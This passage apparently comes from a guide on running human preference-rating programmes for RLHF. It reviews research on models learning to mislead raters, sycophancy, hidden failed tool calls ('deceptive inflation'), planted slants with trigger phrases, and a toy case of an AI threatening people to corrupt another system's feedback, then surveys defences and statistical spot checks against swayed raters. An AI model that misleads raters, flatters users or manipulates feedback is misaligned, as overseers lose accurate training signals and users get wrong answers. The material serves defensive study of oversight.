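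Even a slight preference can grow a good deal in training. In the idealised version of the process that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, if all answers of one kind earn the same reward:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

The odds compare two kinds of answer, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user wrongly believes that boiling water removes lead, and before training the model agrees in half its answers. If 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, and the model then agrees 88% of the time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have cut agreement to 12%.

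### Wrong answers that raters approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes errors harder to spot by having people judge the output of small models from before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

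The table shows how often people approved an answer that was wrong.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

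Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds rather than 540), so laziness doesn't explain the difference. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a student wrote, but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

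Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model scored each argument without the story. It was given only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. The model in training received just the first 482 tokens of each story. The critics used GPT-4o to check these shortened stories and found that about 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer. The programming model also received incomplete descriptions for roughly a third of its problems.

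The critics repaired one of the three setups, the reading task whose reward model was built from Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could take in that much text, and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy above 70%, compared with around chance in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the misleading behaviour seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts.

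Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often readers would approve the repaired model's mistakes. They did not retrain the models in the other two setups either.

In a reply that the critics published with their findings, Wen and colleagues said the flaws in the reward were deliberate. A reward model without the article imitates raters who have too little time to check a long text, they argued, and many companies have to cut long texts because they lack the computing power to train on them. They said they had neither told the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so, and they still describe the behaviour as unintended. The critics complain that the paper never mentions the missing article. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, which do not include the article, but a reader could easily miss what this means.

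The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces a model that is good at arguing for wrong answers. It does not undermine the measurements of people, in which hurried readers approved about two-thirds of such a model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, the best-known case being the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A rating programme can at least avoid the faults they found by checking that the reward model receives everything the raters had, and that no software has truncated it.

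### When part of the work is hidden

Evaluators often lack information they need to judge an answer, and a reward model that is never given the story is an extreme case. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to find a water filter certified to remove lead. The agent searches a certification database, the search fails, and it recommends a filter from memory. If raters see only a tidy final message, they will probably assume that the search worked.

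Theorists call this partial observability. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, imagines the events that could have produced it, and rates the average value of those possibilities. Training then maximises what raters believe about the agent's work instead of its true value. The two are related by:

believed value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the agent that scores best with these raters is not the one that does the best work, the raters must overestimate the top scorer's work more than the better agent's, underestimate it less, or both. This is because they believe the top scorer's work is at least as good, when in fact it is no better.

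Theorists call an increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, and hiding a failed search is an example. Reducing underestimation can also have a downside, which they call overjustification. An agent might spend its time documenting checks it has already made instead of making new ones, much as a child told to vacuum the house might clean only the rooms where a parent is watching.

The theory assumes unlimited data, perfect training and raters who could judge the work properly if they saw all of it, so it cannot be used to predict how large either effect will be. But it does show that some errors have nothing to do with haste. Even 25 raters with a whole afternoon each cannot mark down a failed search that the screen doesn't show. The direct remedy is to show raters the agent's actions and their results. A developer could also correct the ratings by modelling what raters believe when they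 see a given message, but this procedure is still theoretical.

### Agreeing with the user

Agreement is the best-studied way for an answer to look right. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who needs correcting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the newest large study of it in human ratings. The study used an AI grader to measure how strongly each answer validated the user's claims in three sets of preference comparisons. It then calculated the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

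| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the popular explanation that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how people are asked to judge, since Arena's visitors choose what they personally like while Community Alignment is designed to collect diverse values. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison does not isolate the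 effect of the instructions.

Reward models can favor sycophancy on particular prompts even if they favor it only weakly on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored agreeing with the user above correcting them. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

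In an earlier experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) showed crowd workers without internet access a user's misconception and two replies, one that endorsed it persuasively and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The quality of the correction also seems to matter a good deal. A reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 rated the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare correction. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. A programme that tests raters with a polished endorsement and a curt "that's wrong" would therefore partly measure their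 preference for politeness.

One simple precaution is to stop raters from judging answers to prompts they wrote themselves. A rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to like an answer that repeats it, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that independent raters would reduce this bias. The paper does not test this conjecture, and independent raters can still share a misconception. Shared working conditions may also bias them in the same direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

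### When good answers carry a slant

A slant can spread without raters liking it. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues described earlier, a model that used the word "AI" in its better answers came to use it in all of its answers. The researchers had taught it this habit by training it on accurate, safe answers full of "AI" and poor answers that told users to do harmful things without warning, all written by GPT-4.1-mini.

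The human evidence is narrower than the headline suggests. Twenty people recruited through Prolific each read 50 prompts with four answers per prompt and picked the best and worst answers. As reported earlier, the word appeared in the preferred answer but not the rejected one far more often than the reverse. These people chose sensibly given how bad the alternatives were. Hahm and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4.1 judge favored the word itself, but they did not test this in the human raters.

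Even in a version where the slanted answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share containing "AI" from 11% to 33%. Using outside reward models did not help. Four of them preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar, but they still favoured the slanted answers when choosing among the model's own, because those answers were better. Even careful raters face the same difficulty if every competent answer in the queue recommends a filter, because they must either promote filters or reward bad work.

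Hahm and colleagues proposed a detector based on that split in quality. For each prompt, they sampled 512 answers, extracted a language model's numerical representation of each, and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers fell into separate clusters. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the slanted model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was the trigger. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that did. The paper reports a false positive rate of 56%, but that figure is the share of flagged prompts that lacked the trigger. The figures imply that the test wrongly flagged about 17% of all prompts without the trigger. The test is accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but not to discard data automatically.

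Other detectors have also done better on planted faults than on faults that arose in training. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

The methods that reduced the slant also limited how much the answers improved. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons from the improved model and retrained the reward model, which largely suppressed the slant by the fifth round but slowed the improvement in the answers. They then tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist being gamed. One produced answers that beat the starting model's more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained "AI". With the other two, only 59% and 67% of answers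 contained "AI", but the win rates fell to 64% and 70%.

As noted earlier, breaking the link between slant and quality stopped the growth. The programme can weaken this link for a slant it already suspects by adding good answers from another model or having a person edit the slant out of some of the best answers. Raters can then choose a competent answer that doesn't recommend the filter. This doesn't help with a slant that nobody has thought of.

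A model with aims of its own could exploit the same weakness by doing its best work only when an answer also served its aim. It would have to know or guess which answers would be used for training, and keep up the pattern across many prompts. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link ever arises in ordinary training. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adds that an AI system might gain by manipulating the feedback from which a different system learns. In its example, two teams, each made up of a person and an AI, make vaccines. One AI threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's person states a false preference, and that person's AI then learns the wrong goal. This is a toy example that assumes the AI can make the threat, but it suggests that any AI system raters consult might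 have a reason to manipulate their feedback. Raters don't have to work out whether a misleading answer was deliberate, because they need a way to recognize that it is misleading in either case.

### Comparing the defences

The defences differ a good deal in how well anyone has tested them on people.

| Defence | Evidence with human raters | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sources beside the answer | Good for fact-checking | Long sources that nobody has time to read |
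| Checked quotations | Not tested separately | Real quotations out of context |
| A score for each claim | Used in fact-checking, but not tested as a defence | Omissions, and true claims that mislead together |
| Neutral style | Very little | Slants in the content |
| More time | Indirect | Anything the screen does not show |
| AI-written critiques | Help people find flaws in summaries and code | Invented flaws |
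| Debate between two AIs | Better than a single adviser in several experiments | Many mistakes, even after a debate |

Giving raters **sources** has the clearest support. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The assistant's verdicts and confidence scores made people rely on it too much, but search results and excerpts of evidence did not. If the model being rated picks the excerpts, it can pick ones that suit its answer, and a web search about tap water may return articles that the filter manufacturer paid for. It is safer for the programme to choose the evidence, such as the water supplier's test results and the standard for certifying filters, and to mark the relevant passage. Wen's readers had the whole text and still approved most of the wrong answers, probably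 because no one can read 3,800 words carefully in three minutes.

Software can **check quotations** by searching the source for the exact words. In their repaired experiment, Chandna and colleagues told the reward model to rely only on quotations found in the source, but they changed several other things at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much the check contributed. The check would catch invented quotations, but not real ones used selectively. For example, one of Wen's texts was a science-fiction story about robot rulers called Belphins. The trained model argued that they were an alien race and supported this with fragments of the story, and a rater wrote that it "provides the evidence needed".

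**Scoring each claim separately** makes raters less likely to accept a false claim because it sounds confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* had people rate individual sentences, but mainly because the correct rating was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole answer. It did not test whether this protects raters from persuasion. Scoring claims separately is also slow. If each answer makes ten claims and each claim takes 30 seconds to check, the 600 filter comparisons from the earlier example would take 100 hours and cost $1,500 at $15 an hour. The programme should also ask raters what each answer leaves out, because answer B can recommend a filter without saying anything false and still fail to tell the user to test the water first.

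There is less evidence for **removing stylistic cues**. A programme could have an editor or another model rewrite both answers in the same plain tone, at similar length and without decorative formatting. Rewriting can lose a caveat or repair a muddled argument, so someone has to check the new versions against the originals. Developers who want a warm tone can ask a separate group of raters to judge the original wording. The cue pairs described earlier would show whether rewriting had made raters less swayed by length and confidence.

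**More time** should help raters, but the evidence is indirect. People without time limits established the correct answers for Wen's reading task, so the questions were answerable, but those people had no persuasive model arguing for the wrong choice. Wen's students spent a little longer on the trained model's programs and made more mistakes, but those programs were also harder to judge, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless. A programme can find out whether it helps on its own tasks by randomly assigning raters three, ten or thirty minutes for the same pairs. Extra time will probably help most when raters also have a source to check, because otherwise they can only reread the argument.

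**AI-written critiques** point out possible flaws before the rater decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but warns that the critics sometimes invented problems. An invented flaw can do as much damage as a missed one if it turns raters against the better answer. Critics should therefore have to quote the sentence they object to and cite the evidence against it, so that the rater can check the objection.

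In a **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded people's answers beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study also reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily be due to chance. People were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, but those who felt very confident afterwards were right more often, so a programme could send the less confident judgments to further raters.

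*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also found that judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. It attributes many human errors to the adviser obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent has a reason to bring up. However, debate may become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

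Preference comparisons suit debate fairly well because one AI can defend answer A while another defends answer B. Debate works best where evidence can settle the disagreement. If two raters differ over how much caution a stranger deserves, a debate may simply reward whichever side argues better.

### When the assistant sways the rater

An AI system that gives raters critiques, evidence or arguments can itself sway their ratings. The danger is greatest when one assistant advises all the raters, as with the shared chatbot discussed earlier. An assistant built from the model whose answers it criticises may also miss the same errors as that model. Using a model from a different developer reduces this risk, but a rival developer has its own interests, and models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

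As with discussion among raters, the programme should record each rater's own judgment first. It should then show raters the assistant's evidence but hide its verdict and confidence score. When two assistants argue, software should randomly assign which answer each defends and which speaks first, so that a more eloquent model does not always argue for the same side.

The programme can also use the first judgments to measure whether the assistant does more good than harm. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80% of the time on their own, 90% when the assistant argues for it, and 65% when the assistant argues against it. Good advice then raises accuracy by 10 points and bad advice lowers it by 15, so the assistant has to be right more than 60% of the time to improve the ratings. The programme can estimate these figures using pairs in which one answer is clearly better. It would tell raters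 that the assistant's advice will sometimes be wrong, then instruct the assistant to defend the worse answer in some of the pairs. Each contested topic needs a separate estimate, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong about nearly every water filter.

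## Designing spot checks that catch swayed ratings

Pairs with one clearly better answer can show whether an assistant misleads raters, and can help show whether a campaign has reached them. A gold question is such a pair, mixed into ordinary work, whose correct answer the programme already knows. In an expert audit, the programme samples pairs that raters have already judged and has a specialist judge them again. Unlike attention checks, both methods can test a rater's judgment.

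Gold questions are easy to mark and give results at once, but someone has to find or write them beforehand, and raters may learn to recognise them. An audit examines the ratings that will train the model, and raters can't treat audited pairs differently because the pairs are chosen after they are rated. But a specialist has to spend time on each audited pair, and may just have a different opinion from the rater.

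### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose two criteria for preference data. A gold question should have a certain answer, and it should look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they run a reward model over unrated pairs and calculate:

certainty = |P(A preferred to B) − ½|

One paper keeps the pairs with the highest certainty. On most of the six public datasets it tested, the reward model agreed with the human choice on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. The paper suggests that experts filter the shortlist and that a programme use between a few tens and a hundred questions.

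An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared realistic gold questions with obvious ones that told people which option to select. On the other pairs, the accuracy gap between people who got every gold question right and people who missed at least one was wider for the realistic questions. Realistic gold questions therefore seem better at separating careful raters from careless ones. The experiment is weaker evidence that gold questions make anyone more careful, although the paper describes the gap as an influence on behaviour.

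This way of choosing questions has a serious weakness against a campaign. If the filter manufacturer has already swayed the raters whose choices trained the reward model, the model may predict with high confidence that answer B is better. The programme would then penalise honest raters for choosing A. The programme can reduce this risk by using a reward model trained on ratings from before the campaign, and by having an expert work out each answer from the evidence without seeing the model's prediction. The method also tends to leave out disputed subjects, where the model's predictions are least confident, so somebody has to write gold questions for the topics in the threat assessment.

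In half of the spot-check questions about water filters, the answer recommending a filter should be wrong, perhaps because the supplier's tests found nothing that the filter removes. In the other half it should be right, because a test found lead and the filter is certified to remove it. Careless raters fail both kinds of question at similar rates, while raters swayed by the manufacturer mostly fail the first kind. The better answer should be the longer one in only half of the questions, or raters who prefer long answers may appear to favour filters.

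### How many to use

A common rule of thumb sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of items a rater judges. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied people estimating quantities such as prices. Each person may tend to guess high or low. The researchers measure that tendency on k items with known answers and subtract it from the person's other estimates. Extra known items measure it better but leave fewer of the person's ℓ answers for the items that matter. The expected squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to:

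(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

This is smallest when the number of gold questions is close to the square root of the number of items a rater judges, so a rater who judges 1,000 items would see about 32 gold questions. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about 50.

The same paper examines a method that needs far fewer known answers because it also scores people by how well they fit with everyone else. The method did badly when the researchers ran it on the false assumption that nobody guessed systematically high or low. Under that assumption, it worked best with known answers for almost half the items, and was still less accurate than the simpler method. A campaign creates this kind of systematic error in many raters at once. In one of the paper's datasets, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. The researchers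 could detect this by comparing the estimates with the real prices, but not by comparing them with one another.

The rule minimises error in the final estimates. It is not designed to detect a campaign, and it does not specify which topics the questions should cover. If 4% of a rater's work concerns water and the gold questions follow the same mix, about one of the 32 will be about water.

### Finding a corrupted answer, and knowing it when found

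Suppose a campaign corrupts half of a rater's answers about water. Since water makes up 4% of the work, this is 2% of all the rater's answers. If a check always exposes a corrupted answer when it lands on one, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the corrupted share of the answers being sampled. Across all the rater's work, q is 2%, so 50 random checks have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of including at least one corrupted answer. Among the water questions, q is 50%, so five random checks have a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance. Reaching the same chance by sampling from all the rater's work would take 172 checks.

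Unswayed raters also make mistakes. If they fail 20% of gold questions on this topic, each has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of failing at least one of five, so one failure doesn't prove that a rater was swayed.

In this example, a swayed rater fails about 60% of the questions on which the filter answer is wrong, made up of the half that the campaign corrupted and a fifth of the rest. If the programme flagged only raters who failed three or more of the five questions, it would still flag 6% of the unswayed raters and miss 32% of the swayed ones. In a pool of 100 raters, ten of them swayed, it would flag about seven swayed raters and five unswayed ones.

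Pooling the results across raters gives a much clearer answer. Ten raters with five checks each make 50 checks, and the programme could treat 15 or more failures as a warning. Unswayed raters would trigger that warning about 6% of the time. If the campaign had swayed half of the ten, the group would have fewer than 15 failures only about 4% of the time. The programme would know that something was wrong with the group's ratings on water, but not which members to suspect.

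Weaker persuasion takes more checks to detect. If a campaign raises the failure rate from 20% to 30% across the whole pool, the programme needs about 200 checks for similar reliability. That is only two per rater in a pool of 100, but looking for a shift of that size in one person's record would be hopeless.

This use of a warning level is a form of acceptance sampling, a manufacturing method that *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies to annotation. The programme chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it will tolerate rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. It then looks for the smallest sample that meets those limits. This can take up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the failure rate. The programme can often reduce the number of checks further by working in two stages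 and stopping after the first if the result is clear.

Klie and colleagues complain that most annotation projects pick sample sizes without statistical justification. Small samples can be badly misleading. If an expert finds three wrong ratings in a sample of 30, the estimated error rate is 10%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%.

All these calculations depend on the 20% failure rate for unswayed raters. The programme has to measure that rate by giving the same questions to raters the campaign has not reached, or a batch of unusually hard questions would look like a campaign. Including both questions where the filter answer is wrong and questions where it is right gives a further check, because hard questions should raise the failure rate on both kinds. Swayed raters in the example would fail 60% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, where the campaign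 corrects half of their ordinary mistakes.

### What experts can learn by re-rating

Expert audits are less informative about individual raters than managers might expect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is:

(1 + cη) / 2

The number c depends on how clear the pairs are to careful raters and the expert. If they each choose answer A 95% of the time, c is 0.81, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert on about 90% of pairs. If they each choose A only 60% of the time, c is 0.04 and agreement is 52%. Random clicking produces 50% agreement in both cases, so on close pairs an expert can hardly distinguish a careful rater from someone who reads nothing.

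Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four public datasets they examined, judging one rater reasonably reliably would take 100 to 500 checks, even under ideal conditions. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, experts would therefore need to re-rate several hundred of them each week. They point out that a company with enough experts to do this could simply have them do the rating. They prefer repeated pairs, which are cheaper but, as noted earlier, miss persuasion.

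An audit aimed at a campaign can do better, because it can pool results across raters and sample only the threatened topic. It should include similar numbers of ratings for and against the filter, so that auditors check enough ratings of the rarer choice, and then reweight the results when estimating the overall error rate. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a useful way to keep the auditor blind. In that study, a person checked 400 labels assigned by an AI judge, 100 from each of its four categories. The researchers shuffled the items and hid the judge's label, its reasoning and the name of the model under test. A rating programme can likewise hide the rater's identity and choice from the auditor.

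AI can also screen ratings before a person looks at them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of preferences about privacy, a language model checked every rater's written explanations and flagged vague ones. People then reviewed the raters with many flags, and the researchers deleted all the work of those confirmed as poor. This is a sensible way to find lazy raters, but not raters who have been persuaded.

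### Feedback, pay and penalties

A programme can keep its gold questions hidden or show raters how they did on them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested the second approach in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), with workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. After submitting a gold image, a worker saw the correct boxes beside their own. The table shows how closely the workers' boxes matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

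| How workers met the gold questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| All at the start, with a warning about poor work | 75.5 |
| One image in five, with a warning | 75.5 |
| One image in five, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
| Frequent at first, then rarer, with a warning | 75.7 |
| As above, plus a running score, bonus tiers and extra tests after a failure | 79.3 |

The difference between warnings and bonuses could be chance. In the "frequent at first" schedule, gold images came at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 50, and then once in every 20. Over 100 images, this schedule used 11 gold images instead of 20. Work quality held steady, whereas it declined over time when all the gold images came at the start. The best version changed several things at once, so the study does not show which change helped.

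These results transfer only partly to preference comparisons, because the position of a face is not a matter of opinion. If raters see the "correct" answer to a question about a disputed law, they learn what the question's author thinks and may repeat it next time. Showing raters the gold answer is safer for plain rules in the guide, such as marking down an answer that recommends a purchase without stating the risk. The programme should keep gold answers on contested topics hidden, and should retire any gold question it has revealed.

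Many programmes also tie pay to the results. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a bonus for passing a test made of n gold questions. They prove that the company's loss, compared with seeing each rater's effort directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and that no pass-or-fail bonus designed to produce the ideal effort can guarantee a faster rate. This is much slower than the exponential improvement that ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters respond to the test. Someone who is almost certain to pass can work a little less hard and still usually pass, so effort drifts towards the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain.

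Paying in proportion to the score works better in theory. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the loss then shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks. If these rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to 25% of its original size, compared with about 42% under a pass mark. Both papers assume that raters dislike financial risk and choose only how much effort to make. Neither covers raters who have been bribed or persuaded.

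The programme also needs trusted ratings to compare raters' answers with. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, recommend paying raters for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on a random selection of items and paying a flat rate for the rest. They proved that this scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations to make honest effort worthwhile than a large class of schemes that also reward raters for matching one another. Raters rewarded for matching can coordinate on something easy to see, such as length, without reading closely.

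In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) try to replace quality checks with adjustments to pay and workloads. They tested the idea only in simulations. By collusion they mean skilled workers passing tasks to less skilled ones, so their scheme offers little protection against coordinated efforts to sway ratings.

Checks can deter bribery if raters have enough to lose. Suppose the manufacturer pays $10 for each false rating, and the programme audits 5% of ratings on the topic. A rater who cares only about money would refuse if being caught cost more than $200. Auditing 20% lowers that figure to $50. But the programme can't fairly impose such a loss after one failed check when honest raters fail a fifth of the time.

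Swayed raters expect to pass spot checks, so no bonus or fine will deter them, and punishing them for an honest opinion would be unfair. When pooled results suggest a campaign, the programme should hold back the affected ratings and collect new ones from raters outside the campaign's reach. It should give the original raters other work at the same pay, since their judgments on unrelated subjects may be good.

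### When raters can recognise the gold

Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify likely gold questions by pooling information about their tasks. The method exploits the limited number of gold questions in circulation, and it still worked against random ordering and several kinds of automatically generated gold questions. Workers who used it spent more time on the suspected gold questions but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. But raters paid by the manufacturer could use the same information to judge the gold questions honestly and slant the rest.

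The obvious precaution is a large pool of gold questions. If 100 raters each see 30 gold questions, the programme needs 3,000 showings. With a pool of 100, each question goes to 30 raters. If only five raters judge each ordinary pair, the programme would need 600 gold questions to match, and should retire each one after five showings. Gold questions should also be built from real prompts and the same models' answers, because specially written ones tend to stand out. Shortlisting by reward model makes a large pool cheaper to build, but has the weakness described above.

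*Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, a related paper by the same researchers, reports that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice. A programme should therefore expect these precautions to slow colluding raters down, and should spend part of its budget on audits after submission, which leave those raters no marked items to find. Audits can also reveal when raters are recognising gold questions. For example, a programme should investigate a rater who is right on 95% of gold questions but only 70% of equally clear audited pairs.

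### Questions without an agreed answer

The most important limit on gold questions is that they catch a swayed rater only if they cover the campaign's subject. The programme can write such questions about water filters because test results and certificates settle many of the answers.

No certificate settles whether a disputed law is fair. If the programme invents a correct answer, raters who disagree with its managers will fail the check, and the remaining raters will share the managers' opinion. An expert audit has the same problem. Audits are also least useful for judging a rater's care when reasonable people are evenly split, as the formula for expert agreement shows.

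One partial solution is to test whether raters apply the same standard to both sides. Suppose the guide tells them to mark down an answer that presents one side's argument as fact. The programme writes two versions of a comparison, one with a flawed answer that supports a law and one with a flawed answer that opposes it, and gives them to different raters. Raters can see the flaw in either version whatever they think of the law. If they catch it 80% of the time when the answer opposes the law and 55% of the time when it supports the law, the pool of raters leans towards the law.

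The two mirror-image versions must be equally flawed, and people on each side of the dispute should confirm this beforehand. Even then, the test cannot distinguish the effect of a campaign from raters' long-held opinions. Some questions, such as how much caution a stranger deserves, have no usable mirror image. For these, the programme can check that raters have understood the facts, but it has no grounds for passing or failing raters on their preferences.

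### Who audits the auditors

Auditors can be careless, biased or bribed too. The best evidence on how to keep them honest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal standard.

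For half the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

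A data vendor has a similar conflict of interest when it audits its own raters and gets paid only for work that passes. The developer can copy the Gujarat arrangement by drawing the sample itself, assigning auditors at random and paying them the same whether they pass or fail a rating. A second expert can then repeat a fifth of the audits without seeing the first auditor's verdict.

Repeating a measurement works well for smoke because there is a true reading to compare with, but two auditors can agree on a rating because they share a bias. For example, two specialists can agree that a household needs a filter because both trained in the filter industry. The programme should therefore choose second auditors with different backgrounds from the first and require both to cite evidence for factual judgments. It also has to watch its own staff, because a developer that passes every audit may still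 have written a slanted guide, and an auditor who follows that guide will approve slanted ratings.

The people who write gold questions may need closer supervision than the auditors, because their answers help decide which raters keep their jobs. An insider who slipped in a few slanted questions could gradually remove everyone who disagreed. Before a question enters the pool, a second person should answer it without seeing the proposed answer, and the programme should record the evidence for the answer it adopts. Raters also need a way to challenge questions. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend this for visible gold, where workers are shown their supposed mistakes, but audits can also let raters challenge hidden gold questions once those are retired. If many reliable raters fail the same question, the question may be wrong, or a campaign may have reached them all. The programme has to recheck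 the evidence to find out which, because a vote among those raters would favour any campaign that had reached them.

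## Calibrating raters and watching for drift

Reliable raters may also fail a gold question together because their training taught them a different standard from the one the question's author intended. Calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard and checking that they still do. It improves ordinary ratings and also helps a programme detect a campaign, because the programme needs a baseline to tell whether raters' judgments have shifted.

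### From written criteria to a qualifying test

Clinical researchers have a well-developed routine for qualifying raters. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes it for raters who score the severity of schizophrenia on a standard scale. They take a tutorial that explains each item, then watch and score a recorded interview. Afterwards they see the expert score for each item and the reason for it. The expert scores come from four or five experienced clinicians who scored the same interview independently. A rater qualifies by reaching a reliability of 0.80 against these scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

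A programme can prepare its raters with a written guide, practice examples and a qualifying test. The guide might tell raters to mark down an answer that recommends a purchase without explaining the risk, and include an answer about water filters that breaks this rule. Raters then practise on other pairs of answers and read an explanation after each one. The qualifying test should use pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

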